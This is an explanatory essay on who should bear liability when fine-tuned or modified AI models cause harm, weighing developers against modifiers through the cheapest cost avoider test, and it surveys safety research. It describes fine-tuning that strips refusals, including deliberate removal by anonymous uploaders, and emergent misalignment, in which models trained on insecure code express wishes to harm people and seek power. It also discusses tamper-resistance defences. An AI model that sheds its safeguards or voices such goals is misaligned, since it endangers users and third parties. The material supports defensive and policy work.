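# Who should pay for harm from modified AI models: fine-tuners, other modifiers and the cheapest cost avoider test

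## What does it mean to ask who could have avoided the harm most cheaply?

Liability for modified AI models concerns who pays when one organisation trains a model, someone else changes it, and the changed version injures a third person. The two main candidates are the developer, which trained the original model, and the modifier, who changed its behaviour. The standard test in the economics of accident law is to charge the "cheapest cost avoider", meaning whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Guido Calabresi, a law professor at Yale, set out this test in *The Costs of Accidents* in 1970. Applying it to AI depends on what developers and modifiers can each do to a model.

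### Models and the people who modify them

A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. In modern AI, the function consists of a huge array of numbers, called weights, which nobody writes by hand. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes how developers set these weights. They start with more or less random values, feed in a stretch of text, compare the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjust the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. After enough rounds of this "pre-training", on much of the text on the internet, the system can predict text but do nothing else, and further training makes it useful. A foundation model is one that is trained on such broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks.

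Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. It can teach a model to answer legal questions, write in a house style, or refuse to give advice on making weapons. A model's refusals are therefore stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, and more fine-tuning can change them.

Safeguards are features meant to stop a model from causing harm. Trained refusals are one kind. Filters are another kind, and are separate programs that screen what users type and what the model answers. A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the pre-training data (data filtering), so that the model never learns it.

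How much of this still holds depends heavily on how the developer releases the model. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model through a website or programming interface. Some offer hosted fine-tuning, where the customer supplies the examples and the developer runs the training on its servers. The customer gets a customised model but never holds the weights. The developer can watch for attempts to remove the safeguards through training and can cut the customer off. Ramakrishnan calls such protections "decidedly imperfect" but substantial.

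Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download, copy and change. A person with modest technical skill can then fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, and anyone running it can leave off any filter that ships with it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of open-weight policy in several jurisdictions, points out that the developer also can't take the weights back after release.

A modifier is anyone other than the developer who changes a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it or editing its weights. Modifiers vary widely. One could be a company that sells software to hospitals and fine-tunes a model on clinical notes, with a registered address, customers, contracts and probably an insurer. Another could be an anonymous user who uploads an altered copy to a public repository and never logs in again. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*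 (2026), the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that misuse is harder to prevent and to trace when weights are open.

### Calabresi's test

The test rests on the claim, quoted by Posner (2005) in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, that accident law's main job is to "reduce the sum of the costs of accidents and the costs of avoiding accidents". On this view, the law should let accidents happen when they cost less than preventing them would. Banning cars, for example, would prevent nearly all car crashes but leave society worse off. The costs of prevention include the benefits people give up for safety, which matters a good deal for AI, where the surest precaution is often to withhold something useful.

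Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), in an encyclopedia entry on liability rules, use a result associated with the economist Ronald Coase to explain why a court must choose who bears the loss. If bargaining cost nothing, everyone who might cause or suffer an accident could agree beforehand that the party with the cheapest precaution would take it. In practice such bargaining costs far too much. A hospital patient cannot negotiate with a software firm's engineers, let alone with an anonymous uploader. The court therefore assigns the loss to the party who would have taken the precaution under that agreement, whether that is the injurer, the victim or a third party.

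Calabresi originally defined the cheapest cost avoider by imagining that some arbitrary person, such as an insurer, had to cover every loss. The cheapest cost avoider is the party whom that insurer would find it most worthwhile to bribe into behaving differently. For modified models, the insurer might be deciding whether to spend its next dollar on the developer's training run or on the modifier's testing. The test does not depend on blame, so the party worth bribing may have behaved quite normally.

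Posner, a judge and one of the founders of the economic study of law, thinks the test is a useful way to begin but has complaints about the rest of Calabresi's book. One that bears directly on AI is that Calabresi tended to treat a lawsuit as a contest between one injurer and one victim. If a drunk driver with faulty tyres causes a crash that either sobriety or sound tyres would have prevented, the victim would sue both the driver and the tyre manufacturer. Someone hurt by a modified model is in much the same position and could sue both the modifier and the developer.

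The test also assumes that liability changes behaviour. Posner cites a small body of research that supports this, mostly on car accidents, where part of the effect comes through insurance premiums. The test further assumes that a court can find the chosen party and collect damages from it, which is impossible if that party is "judgment-proof", meaning unable to pay.

### The Hand formula, and how it differs

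Courts more often ask whether a particular defendant was negligent, meaning careless by the law's standard. Ramakrishnan finds that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability (liability for civil wrongs) that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law. The usual economic reading of negligence comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a shipping case that Hand (1947) decided for a federal appeals court in New York.

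In January 1944 a tug's crew adjusted the mooring lines of a row of barges in New York harbour, and the row broke loose soon afterwards. A tanker's propeller holed one barge, the *Anna C*, which sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and nobody noticed the leak. Was the owner at fault for leaving the barge unattended? Judge Learned Hand wrote that the answer depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is negligent when

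B < P × L.

Here is an example with invented figures. A hospital software firm has fine-tuned a model and could spend $20,000 a year retesting its safeguards and repairing any that have slipped. Doing so would cut the yearly chance of a serious injury from 1.2 percent to 0.2 percent, and the injury would cost $5 million. The precaution removes one percentage point of risk, so P × L is $50,000. That exceeds $20,000, and a firm that skips the work is negligent. If the injury would cost only $1 million, P × L falls to $10,000 and the firm may reasonably do without. (Hand did not spell out whether he meant total or additional risk. Schäfer and Schönenberger assume he meant additional, as this example does, since the sensible comparison is between one more unit of care and the harm that it removes.)

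Courts apply the formula to each party separately, so several can fail it at once, as happened with the *Anna C*. Either better mooring or an attendant on board to call for help would have prevented the sinking. Hand divided the loss from the sinking equally among the barge's owner, the tug's owner and the company that had chartered the tug.

Calabresi's test compares the parties with each other instead. Suppose an accident would cost $100, and the injurer could prevent it for $5 or the victim for $50. Both precautions pass Hand's formula because each costs less than the accident. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), which Calabresi wrote with fellow law professor Jon Hirschoff, points out a problem with the older rule that a careless victim recovers nothing. The injurer may do nothing, knowing that the victim will spend $50 to avoid bearing the loss, which is $45 more than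 necessary. The article also restated the test as asking which party is best placed to weigh the costs of accidents against the costs of avoiding them, and to act on the result.

According to a footnote in that article, if a $100 safety device prevents ten accidents of equal size, preventing each one costs $10. This matters when comparing developers with other parties, because a developer's safeguard goes out with every copy of the model, and a large cost may be small when divided among all the harms it prevents. But a safeguard that makes the model slightly worse for millions of harmless users imposes a loss on each of them, and the total of those losses should be counted in the safeguard's cost.

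### When one party's care is not enough

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, notes that the "cheapest cost avoider" test assumes either party, acting alone, can prevent the accident by taking some fixed step. In that case, it makes sense for only the party with the lower cost to act, since a second precaution would be wasted. In many accidents, however, each party's care removes only some of the risk, and the total cost is lowest when both take some care.

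The table shows the difference, again with invented figures in thousands of dollars. Care costs the developer 30 and the modifier 10, and the expected harm is 100 if neither takes care.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Expected harm, if either party's care is enough | Total | Expected harm, if both must take care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Developer only | 30 | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
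| Modifier only | 10 | 0 | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Both | 40 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 60 |

If care by either party is enough, making the modifier pay for the harm lowers the total to 10, the lowest possible. If both must take care, making only the modifier pay gives the developer no legal reason to spend anything, and the total stays at 80 when it could be 60.

Splitting losses by a fixed percentage works badly because, as Schäfer and Schönenberger show, a party that pays a fixed fraction of the loss saves only that fraction when it takes care. In the table, once the modifier is careful, the developer's care reduces expected harm by 50. A developer that pays half the losses would have to spend 30 on care to save 25, so it wouldn't spend the money.

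Negligence does better here, at least in theory. Suppose courts require care from both parties, and a party that falls short while the other complies must pay for the whole harm. A developer that avoids spending 30 on care then faces an expected bill of 70, and a modifier that avoids spending 10 faces one of 60, so both take care. Shavell proves the equivalent result for an injurer and a victim, provided courts set the required level of care correctly. To do that, courts need to know how the risk responds to each party's efforts. That is hard to know for AI safeguards, because even the engineers are often unsure.

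### Taking care, and choosing to do the thing at all

Even when both parties take care in that example, 20 of expected harm remains. Under a negligence rule, the victim pays for that harm because neither party was careless. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explained in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that this affects behavior as well as fairness. Negligence gives people a reason to act carefully, but little reason to do a risky activity less often or not at all.

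Schäfer and Schönenberger give the example of an activity worth 100 to the person doing it. Proper precautions cost 80 and leave an expected harm of 30, so society loses 10 each time. A careful person owes nothing under negligence, so they gain 20 and carry on. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm however careful they were, so the same person would face costs of 110 and stop.

More generally, proper care costs x each time someone does the activity, and an accident causing harm h still happens with probability p. In Shavell's model, people under a negligence rule repeat the activity until the benefit of doing it once more falls to x. It would be better for society if they stopped earlier, when the benefit falls to x + ph. The difference, ph, is the expected harm that remains despite proper care, so the problem grows with that harm. Shavell (2024) uses this to explain why courts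 reserve strict liability for dangerous activities, because strict liability adds little if an activity is safe when people do it properly.

For a developer, testing a model before release is a matter of care, while publishing its weights is a matter of activity. For a modifier, care includes checking whether the model still refuses harmful requests after fine-tuning, and activity includes choosing to fine-tune that model or upload the result for strangers. A court can judge care by looking at what similar firms do. Judging activity is harder because the court would have to estimate what the whole activity is worth.

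That difficulty may be a reason for strict liability, which makes somebody pay regardless of fault, but Ramakrishnan has a serious objection. Foundation models produce large benefits for people who never pay the developer, so strict liability would charge the developer for all of the harm while it receives only part of the benefit. The developer could then hold back a model that does more good than harm. Open-weight models are the clearest example, because they let outside researchers study their inner workings and may reduce the power of a few large companies. The same could apply to a modifier who gives away a useful specialist model. The strength of the objection depends on how much of the benefit the liable party doesn't receive, which will vary between modifications.

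### Three cases

Three kinds of modification raise these questions in different ways.

A hospital software firm fine-tunes an open-weight model on clinical notes so that it can answer patients' questions. The notes contain nothing harmful and nobody at the firm wants a less cautious model, but even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards. A patient in a mental health crisis asks the assistant for information that the original model would have withheld, gets it, and comes to harm. The firm could have tested whether fine-tuning had weakened the safeguards, and the developer could perhaps have built refusals that withstood ordinary fine-tuning. The question seems to be whether the firm, the developer or possibly both should have taken more care.

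**Deliberate removal.** An anonymous user downloads the same weights, fine-tunes them until the model stops refusing, and posts the copy online. A stranger uses the copy to break into a company's network. The uploader removed the safeguards on purpose, so it would be odd to ask whether they took enough care. They could prevent the harm by leaving the safeguards in place or not publishing the modified copy. Either choice takes almost no effort, though it can mean giving up some benefits, since some people strip safeguards to study how they fail.

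Fine-tuning can add an ability that the original model lacked. Suppose a biology company fine-tunes a model on specialist virology data to help its own scientists. The developer had filtered such material out of pre-training, so the original model contained little knowledge of the subject. Someone then gets hold of the fine-tuned version and uses it to work with a dangerous pathogen. The original model may have refused every request it should have, but the main protection was that it lacked this knowledge. The company supplied the knowledge from its own data, which the developer may never have seen.

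## How does ordinary fine-tuning weaken safeguards, and what does it cost a modifier to keep them?

Researchers have known since 2023 that harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals, as it did for the hospital software firm in the first of those cases. In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on data including Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They gave each model 330 harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of prohibited use, and had GPT-4 grade the replies for harm from 1 to 5.

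After one pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, the share of replies with the worst grade rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama. Fine-tuning on Dolly raised the shares somewhat less, to 23.9 and 12.1 percent. Qi and colleagues used the official fine-tuning recipe for Llama, so a modifier could follow the instructions exactly and still end up with a less safe model.

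### Why harmless examples weaken refusals

Fine-tuning makes the answers in the training set more probable. Written out, it looks for the change Δθ to the weights θ that minimises

−Σ log p(answer | prompt; θ + Δθ),

where the sum runs over the training examples. If none of the examples contains a harmful request, the sum has no term for refusing one. A change that improves the model's clinical answers and also ruins its refusals scores just as well as a change that only improves the answers.

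This explains why refusals can fade, but not why they fade so often. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for the reason in the activations of Llama 3 8B, the numbers that pass between the model's layers as it processes text. It identified one direction in these numbers that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and a second that separates compliant answers from refusals. After harmless fine-tuning, the two kinds of request were still easy to tell apart, but the activations had moved well towards compliance along the second direction. The model could still distinguish a dangerous request but had become readier to answer whatever it received, which is roughly what one would expect after training on examples in which every request gets a helpful reply. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds that harmless examples can do particular damage when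 the original model would have refused them, because the switch from refusing to answering can carry over to requests that really are harmful.

Safety can also decline unevenly during training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, made a deliberately harmful copy of a model and treated the difference between its weights and the original's as a "danger direction". They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and measured how far its weights had moved in that direction at each step. The weights moved quickly early in training, while the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The score dropped sharply to below 1 later, when the weights were moving more slowly. Llama 3.1 8B declined more evenly on Alpaca, so the drop is not always sudden. But a modifier who tests halfway through training and finds little wrong could be badly misled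 about the finished model.

### How large the effect is

Most later experiments report the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. This is usually called the "attack success rate", even when there is no attack, so "harmful-response rate" is clearer here. The tests and automated graders differ between papers, so the figures are best for comparing models within one experiment.

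In the DataShield experiments, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 10,000 examples from either the Alpaca or the Dolly collection. Llama 3 8B started with a harmful-response rate of 12.75 percent on a set of direct harmful requests. Training on Alpaca raised it to 23.75 percent, and training on Dolly raised it to 79 percent. Llama 3.1 8B, the next version of the same model, started at 11 percent and rose to 61.75 percent with Alpaca and 80.5 percent with Dolly. A firm that had tested the Alpaca data on the older version and found modest damage would have learned very little about its effect on the newer one.

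These models are small by current standards, but they are the kind a small firm can afford to run. Somewhat larger models have the same problem. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes a Dolly experiment in which harmfulness scores rose substantially at every model size, up to 32 billion parameters (individual weights).

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, greatly affects how much fine-tuning weakens safeguards. Qi and colleagues found that higher rates and smaller batches of examples generally did more damage. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that harmfulness rose to a plateau once the rate passed 0.00005, and suggests a lower rate as a simple precaution.

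A high learning rate often gives a better product, but it can also do more damage to safeguards. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, August 2026) fine-tuned three models on seven specific tasks, including mathematics, translation and medical exam questions. Raising the learning rate tenfold, from 0.00002 to 0.0002, generally improved accuracy on the task, but it also substantially increased the safety damage in all three models on most tasks. A firm that adjusts its settings to get the best medical answers, and measures nothing else, will therefore tend to choose the settings that weaken refusals most.

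Earlier work concluded that training a model for one specific task is unlikely to make it harmful by accident. Zhang and colleagues disagree, and think the earlier experiments used unusually robust models and cautious learning rates. Their own results depend heavily on the starting model. Mistral 7B answered 65.5 percent of direct harmful requests before fine-tuning, and lost much more of its safety even at the lower learning rate.

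Medical training does not seem to make a model more careful about medicine by itself. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, compared two general models with medical versions of the same models. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the model with 8 billion parameters and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the one with 32 billion. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found more mixed results. One medical model, UltraMedical, was consistently safer than its original, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. The UltraMedical result matters for liability because it suggests that a careful modifier can do better than its competitors.

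### When narrow training has broad effects

Fine-tuning can make a model comply with requests it would previously have refused. It can also make a model behave badly without being asked, on subjects far from the fine-tuning data, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats emergent misalignment and lost refusals as related but separate failures.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered that after they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with security holes, the model expressed a willingness to harm people and a desire for power in reply to questions unrelated to code (recounted in Schreiber and Goldstein, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026). About 20 percent of replies were misaligned on eight questions that the researchers picked because they gave interesting results, but only 6 percent were misaligned on 48 questions fixed in advance.

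Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code to isolate the effect of the insecure code. Each copy then completed 240 neutral sentences, including one about what it would do after a betrayal. DeepSeek-V3.1's completion described ending the friendship after training on secure code, and a threat with a gun after training on insecure code.

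GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, did so in both training runs. Both have more than 200 billion parameters. Three others became misaligned in only one run, although the data and settings were the same, so a single test run is not reliable.

The results were much worse with medical data. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became misaligned by the same test. This is partly unsurprising because several test sentences concern harm and human safety, which is close to what the training taught. But seven models also became less truthful on general questions. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that models below 70 billion parameters are fairly safe from emergent misalignment. That may hold for insecure code, but it looks doubtful for medicine, since they also cite a 2025 experiment by Chua and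 colleagues in which a 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned replies about 42 percent of the time after training on bad medical data.

A firm that trains a model on bad medical advice can foresee that the model will give bad medical advice, but it would have much more difficulty foreseeing dishonesty about unrelated subjects. Researchers still disagree about the cause. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, some think the training strengthens a misaligned "persona" already in the model, others that the model picks up the intention implied by the data, and others that the training process itself is responsible. Prediction may get easier, since Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards. But it seems too much to expect a small software firm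 to reproduce this research result.

A firm can check for strange behaviour without knowing what causes it. The test with 240 sentences is small enough for almost anyone to run before and after fine-tuning. So by 2026, it seems, modifiers could foresee a general risk of strange behaviour and check for it, even if they could not predict what form it would take. The firm most at risk is probably one whose training data contains unnoticed errors, such as outdated dosing advice in old clinical notes.

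### Adding safety examples

The precautions below are for modifiers who want to keep the safeguards, and they don't stop anyone from deliberately removing them. The most obvious is to add some harmful requests, paired with refusals, to the training data. This restores the missing terms in the sum above, so a change that damages refusals now scores worse.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset with and without added safety examples. Adding 250 safety examples cut the share of replies with the worst grade from 31.8 to 21.8 percent. Using 1,000 brought no further improvement, at 22.1 percent, and the share remained well above the original model's 5.5 percent.

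The DataRx experiments show that the choice of safety examples can matter more than the number. Zhang and colleagues added one safety example for every 100 task examples, drawing them at random from one of two public collections, BeaverTails and Aegis. With no safety data, Llama 3 8B had an average harmful-response rate of 20.24 percent across the seven tasks. Adding examples from Aegis lowered the rate to 7.50 percent, while adding examples from BeaverTails raised it to 59.23 percent. Zhang and colleagues attributed the increase to noisy, low-quality examples in BeaverTails.

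Their own method compares each safety example with the answer the model already gives to the same request, then picks the examples where that answer is furthest from a refusal. The table gives the harmful-response rates, in percent, for the models they trained on medical exam questions.

| Safety examples added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 | 17.5 | 74.6 |
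| BeaverTails, at random | 78.4 | 69.5 | 91.7 |
| BeaverTails, selected | 11.6 | 15.3 | 61.6 |
| Aegis, at random | 3.3 | 27.1 | 31.9 |
| Aegis, selected | 0.8 | 2.3 | 24.6 |

A medical firm that took the standard precaution, using a well-known collection of examples, could have made Llama five times more likely to answer a harmful request. Even the better collection made Qwen less safe when the examples were random. The firm could not have detected these problems from exam scores, which changed by only about a point in any of these cases. Mistral stayed unsafe regardless of which examples were added, so choosing a better base model may protect patients more than anything the firm does later.

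Safety examples cost little money, since the collections are public and adding one example per hundred barely raises the computing bill. Selecting them takes some extra computation and an engineer who can work with a model's activations. The larger drawback is that a model with more safety training also tends to refuse more harmless requests, as Zhang and colleagues found when they varied the proportion of safety data.

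### Screening the firm's own data

A modifier can also look for the harmless examples that weaken safeguards and leave them out. Ordinary toxicity filters are poor at finding these examples because the text isn't toxic. DataShield instead scores each example by how far its answer lies towards compliance, compared with the original model's activations on the same prompt.

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the highest risk scores and got a harmful-response rate of 63.75 percent. Training on the 1,000 with the lowest scores gave 1.5 percent, which is lower than the original model's rate. A firm would want to keep most of its data, so they also tried dropping only the riskiest fifth. This cut the rate for Llama 3.1 8B on Alpaca from 61.75 to 32.5 percent, still about three times the original model's 11 percent. For Llama 3 8B on Dolly, the rate fell from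 79 to 60 percent, which still left the model unsafe.

Wang and colleagues score each training example by the direction in which it pushes the model's weights. Their ranking carried over from a model with 8 billion parameters to one with 32 billion, so a firm could save money by screening its examples on a small model. But it would first have to train one safe and one harmful reference model, then compute a weight update for every example.

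Screening might also force a medical firm to throw away some of its best data and pay clinicians to write replacements. The DataShield paper reports that open-ended questions are more likely to weaken safeguards, and that the answers responsible tend to be long. An assistant for patients needs to learn from examples like these.

### Protecting refusals during training

Engineers have worked for years on "continual learning", teaching a model a new task without making it forget an old one. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats refusing harmful requests as the old task and learning the customer's data as the new one.

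The method that did best overall, Dark Experience Replay (DER), keeps a small store of harmful requests together with the raw scores that the safe model gave to each possible next word. During fine-tuning it minimises

loss on the customer's data + λ × (new scores − stored scores)²,

with the second term averaged over the store. The number λ sets how much the old behaviour counts. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) needs no stored requests, and instead penalises changes in the model's internal response to the customer's own prompts. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) estimates which weights matter most for safety and penalises moving them.

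The table shows what happened when Alssum and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on harmless mathematics or programming data. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Harmful responses after maths training | Maths score | Harmful responses after code training | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 20.4 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
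| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 8.7 | 8.5 |

DER nearly eliminates the harmful responses but lowers task performance by two or three points. Most firms should accept that trade, though a loss of 2.8 points from 24.8 is about a ninth of the model's maths score. DER also works with a small store of requests. In a harder version of the maths test, where a tenth of the training data was harmful, the harmful-response rate was 2.3 percent with 250 stored requests and 3.5 percent with only 50.

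In the same harder test, Alssum and colleagues found that DER and LwF made models more likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. The models refused 1.3 percent of these requests after ordinary fine-tuning, 3.0 percent with LwF and 14.4 percent with DER. Such refusals are an annoyance in a general chatbot, but they matter more in a medical one, because patients often ask alarming but legitimate questions, for example about maximum doses. A medical firm may well prefer LwF for that reason, even though it gives up more accuracy.

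*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a method that needs even less data. The fine-tuned model is trained to imitate the safe model's probabilities for every possible next word, whereas the usual approach teaches it only the single correct refusal. With ten safety examples, this method gave a harmfulness score of 4.6, against 31.5 for the usual approach. Giving safety too much weight in training added hardly any further protection and kept lowering accuracy on the task.

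A firm without the staff for any of this can still stop training earlier or lower the learning rate. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and looked for the last one that showed no emergent misalignment. In five of the seven insecure-code runs that had produced misalignment, that copy had learned at least 90 percent of the task. They had no access to intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so they cut the learning rate to 3 percent of the default. This removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 percent of the task performance.

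Gentle training takes almost no extra computing, and stopping early saves some. But it worked badly for models trained on reckless medical advice. These models became misaligned when they had learned only 39 percent of the task on average, and no run reached 90 percent without becoming misaligned. Stopping early can't separate the skill from the harm when the data itself is harmful, so a medical firm would have to clean its data first.

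### Repairing and testing the finished model

A modifier that discovers the damage late may not have to retrain the model. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents SPECTRA, a repair that edits the weights directly. It takes the direction r that corresponds to refusing in the original model's activations and adds it to the weights of one layer in the fine-tuned model. Where that layer used to output h, it now outputs h + βr. β is large when the activations resemble those for harmful requests and close to zero otherwise, so ordinary questions should get much the same answers as before.

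Chhabra and colleagues tried the repair on medical versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B that other people had published. Harmful responses to medical requests fell from 28.8 to 11.6 percent for Llama and from 20.0 to 5.4 percent for Gemma. Scores on two medical question sets did not change, and wrong refusals of everyday requests rose by 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points. The repair needs no training, but it needs the original model's weights and some trial and error with the settings for each model. They also expect that a sufficiently adaptive attacker could get around it.

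Their figures also show that the standard safety test can miss harmful answers in a model's specialist field. Before the repair, the medical Llama model refused all 100 of the general harmful requests in that test, but answered more than a quarter of the harmful medical ones.

To test adequately, a firm would at least run the same tests on the original and the fine-tuned model, and include harmful requests from its own field. Chhabra and colleagues had to build such tests for law and finance themselves. They had an AI model generate 2,000 candidate requests for each field, then filtered and labelled them by hand, leaving 201 for law and 142 for finance. Medicine already has public tests. The firm should also test multi-turn conversations, because the safety scores of several medical models in *JMedEthicBench* had fallen below 4.0 by the third turn.

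*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) argues that a reliable safety estimate needs several rounds of both fine-tuning and testing, and acknowledges the computing cost. When Schreiber and Goldstein had two AI models grade the same 100 completions, the grades agreed only moderately, so a person also has to read at least the doubtful answers.

### What it would cost a medical software firm

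Suppose a small firm fine-tunes an open model with about 8 billion parameters on 10,000 clinical questions and answers. It wants to try two learning rates and three data mixtures: one with no safety examples and two that each add safety examples from a different collection. Because results vary between runs, it trains each combination three times, for a total of 18 runs. All the money figures in the table are assumptions chosen to show which costs matter.

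| What the firm buys | Assumption | Cost in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for training and tests | 18 runs at $20 | $360 |
| Engineer | 10 days at $800 | $8,000 |
| Clinician to write medical tests and check answers | 5 days at $1,200 | $6,000 |
| Retesting after updates | 2 rounds at $3,000 | $6,000 |
| Total | | $20,360 |

Labour makes up nearly all of the cost. If computing cost ten times as much, the total would rise by only $3,240. If nobody at the firm could run these experiments and it had to hire a consultant at three times the engineer's rate, the total would rise by $16,000. The expense that separates a competent firm from a hobbyist is therefore expertise, since a hobbyist might own an adequate graphics card but not know that training on a harmless data set can weaken a model's refusals.

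The table leaves out the benefits that the firm and its patients give up, which Calabresi's test counts as a cost. Suppose the assistant gets 10,000 questions a month and each wrong refusal leads to a $10 call with a nurse (both figures are again assumptions). If the precautions cause one extra wrong refusal per hundred questions, the calls cost $12,000 a year. If wrong refusals rise by 0.3 percentage points, as they did for the medical Gemma model after its repair, the calls cost $3,600 a year. A clumsy safeguard could easily cost more than the testing, and most of that cost would not appear in the engineering budget.

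The total is then between $24,000 and $32,000. In the earlier Hand formula example, retesting and repair removed $50,000 of expected harm, so a court using those numbers would still find it negligent to skip the work. But the $50,000 was invented, and the real figure is much harder to estimate than the cost. The experiments in this section count harmful answers to test questions. They don't show how many real patients would ask such questions, or how many would be harmed by an answer they might have found through a search engine anyway.

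For its money, the firm would have to know or find out quite a lot:

- how often the original model answers harmful requests, both general and medical, before any fine-tuning;
- whether its clinical data contains wrong or outdated advice;
- which safety examples help this particular model, since the same collection can help one model and harm another;
- how the finished model behaves on medical requests, in long conversations and on unrelated subjects;
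- how many legitimate questions it now refuses.

With open weights and a competent engineer, the firm can discover all of this by itself. Other information would make the work cheaper, but usually only the developer has it. The most useful is probably the original safety training data. In their experiments, Alssum and colleagues did the safety training themselves, with 10,000 examples that they could reuse when fine-tuning. A firm that downloads a model normally has to use a public substitute, which can work badly, as the BeaverTails results show.

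The developer also knows what it left out of the pre-training data, and may have tested how well the refusals survive different learning rates. If it published a safe range of settings, thousands of modifiers could skip part of the search. It could also say where the safeguards are weakest. Qi and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning consistently weakened refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more than others. They suspected that the original safety data covered these subjects less well, but couldn't check because only OpenAI and Meta had the data.

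## How far can a developer make safeguards last in weights it releases, and at what cost?

If refusals survived fine-tuning, the medical firm could skip much of the work described above, and the anonymous uploader would have more trouble removing them. Developers have tried training refusals to resist later changes, and leaving dangerous material out of pre-training so that a model stripped of its refusals can provide less harmful information. In experiments, the effect of leaving material out has lasted much longer than trained refusals. But in the fairly small models tested so far, anyone with the right data could probably add the missing knowledge for less than $100.

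Researchers usually measure tamper resistance, the amount of modification a safeguard survives, in steps or tokens. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a small batch of text. A token is a word or part of a word.

### Training a model against simulated tampering

Ordinary refusal training does not protect refusals from later fine-tuning. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tried to add this protection with a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). In each round of training, the developer attacks a copy of the model with a short burst of fine-tuning, measures how harmful the copy has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage.

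Written out, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × [average harm after attack(θ)] + λ₂ × [loss of ordinary ability in θ],

where attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and the average runs over several such attacks. The second part rises when the model predicts ordinary text less well, or when its activations on that text drift from their earlier values. TAR needs this part because filling the weights with random noise would make a model perfectly tamper-resistant and also useless. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much usefulness the developer will give up for protection.

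How long safeguards last depends a good deal on how the developer measures harm. An earlier approach tried to make the attacker's training error as large as possible. Models trained that way learned to produce huge errors in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then recovered quickly. Tamirisa and colleagues instead rewarded the attacked copy for staying as uncertain as possible about dangerous material, and that uncertainty eventually lasted through the whole simulated attack.

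They used TAR to suppress knowledge of three fields in Llama 3 8B, and tested the model with multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25 percent. They then attacked the model in up to 26 ways, mostly with 500 steps of fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Suppressed field | Questions in that field, no defence | The same, TAR after attacks | Other subjects, no defence | Other subjects, TAR |
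|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

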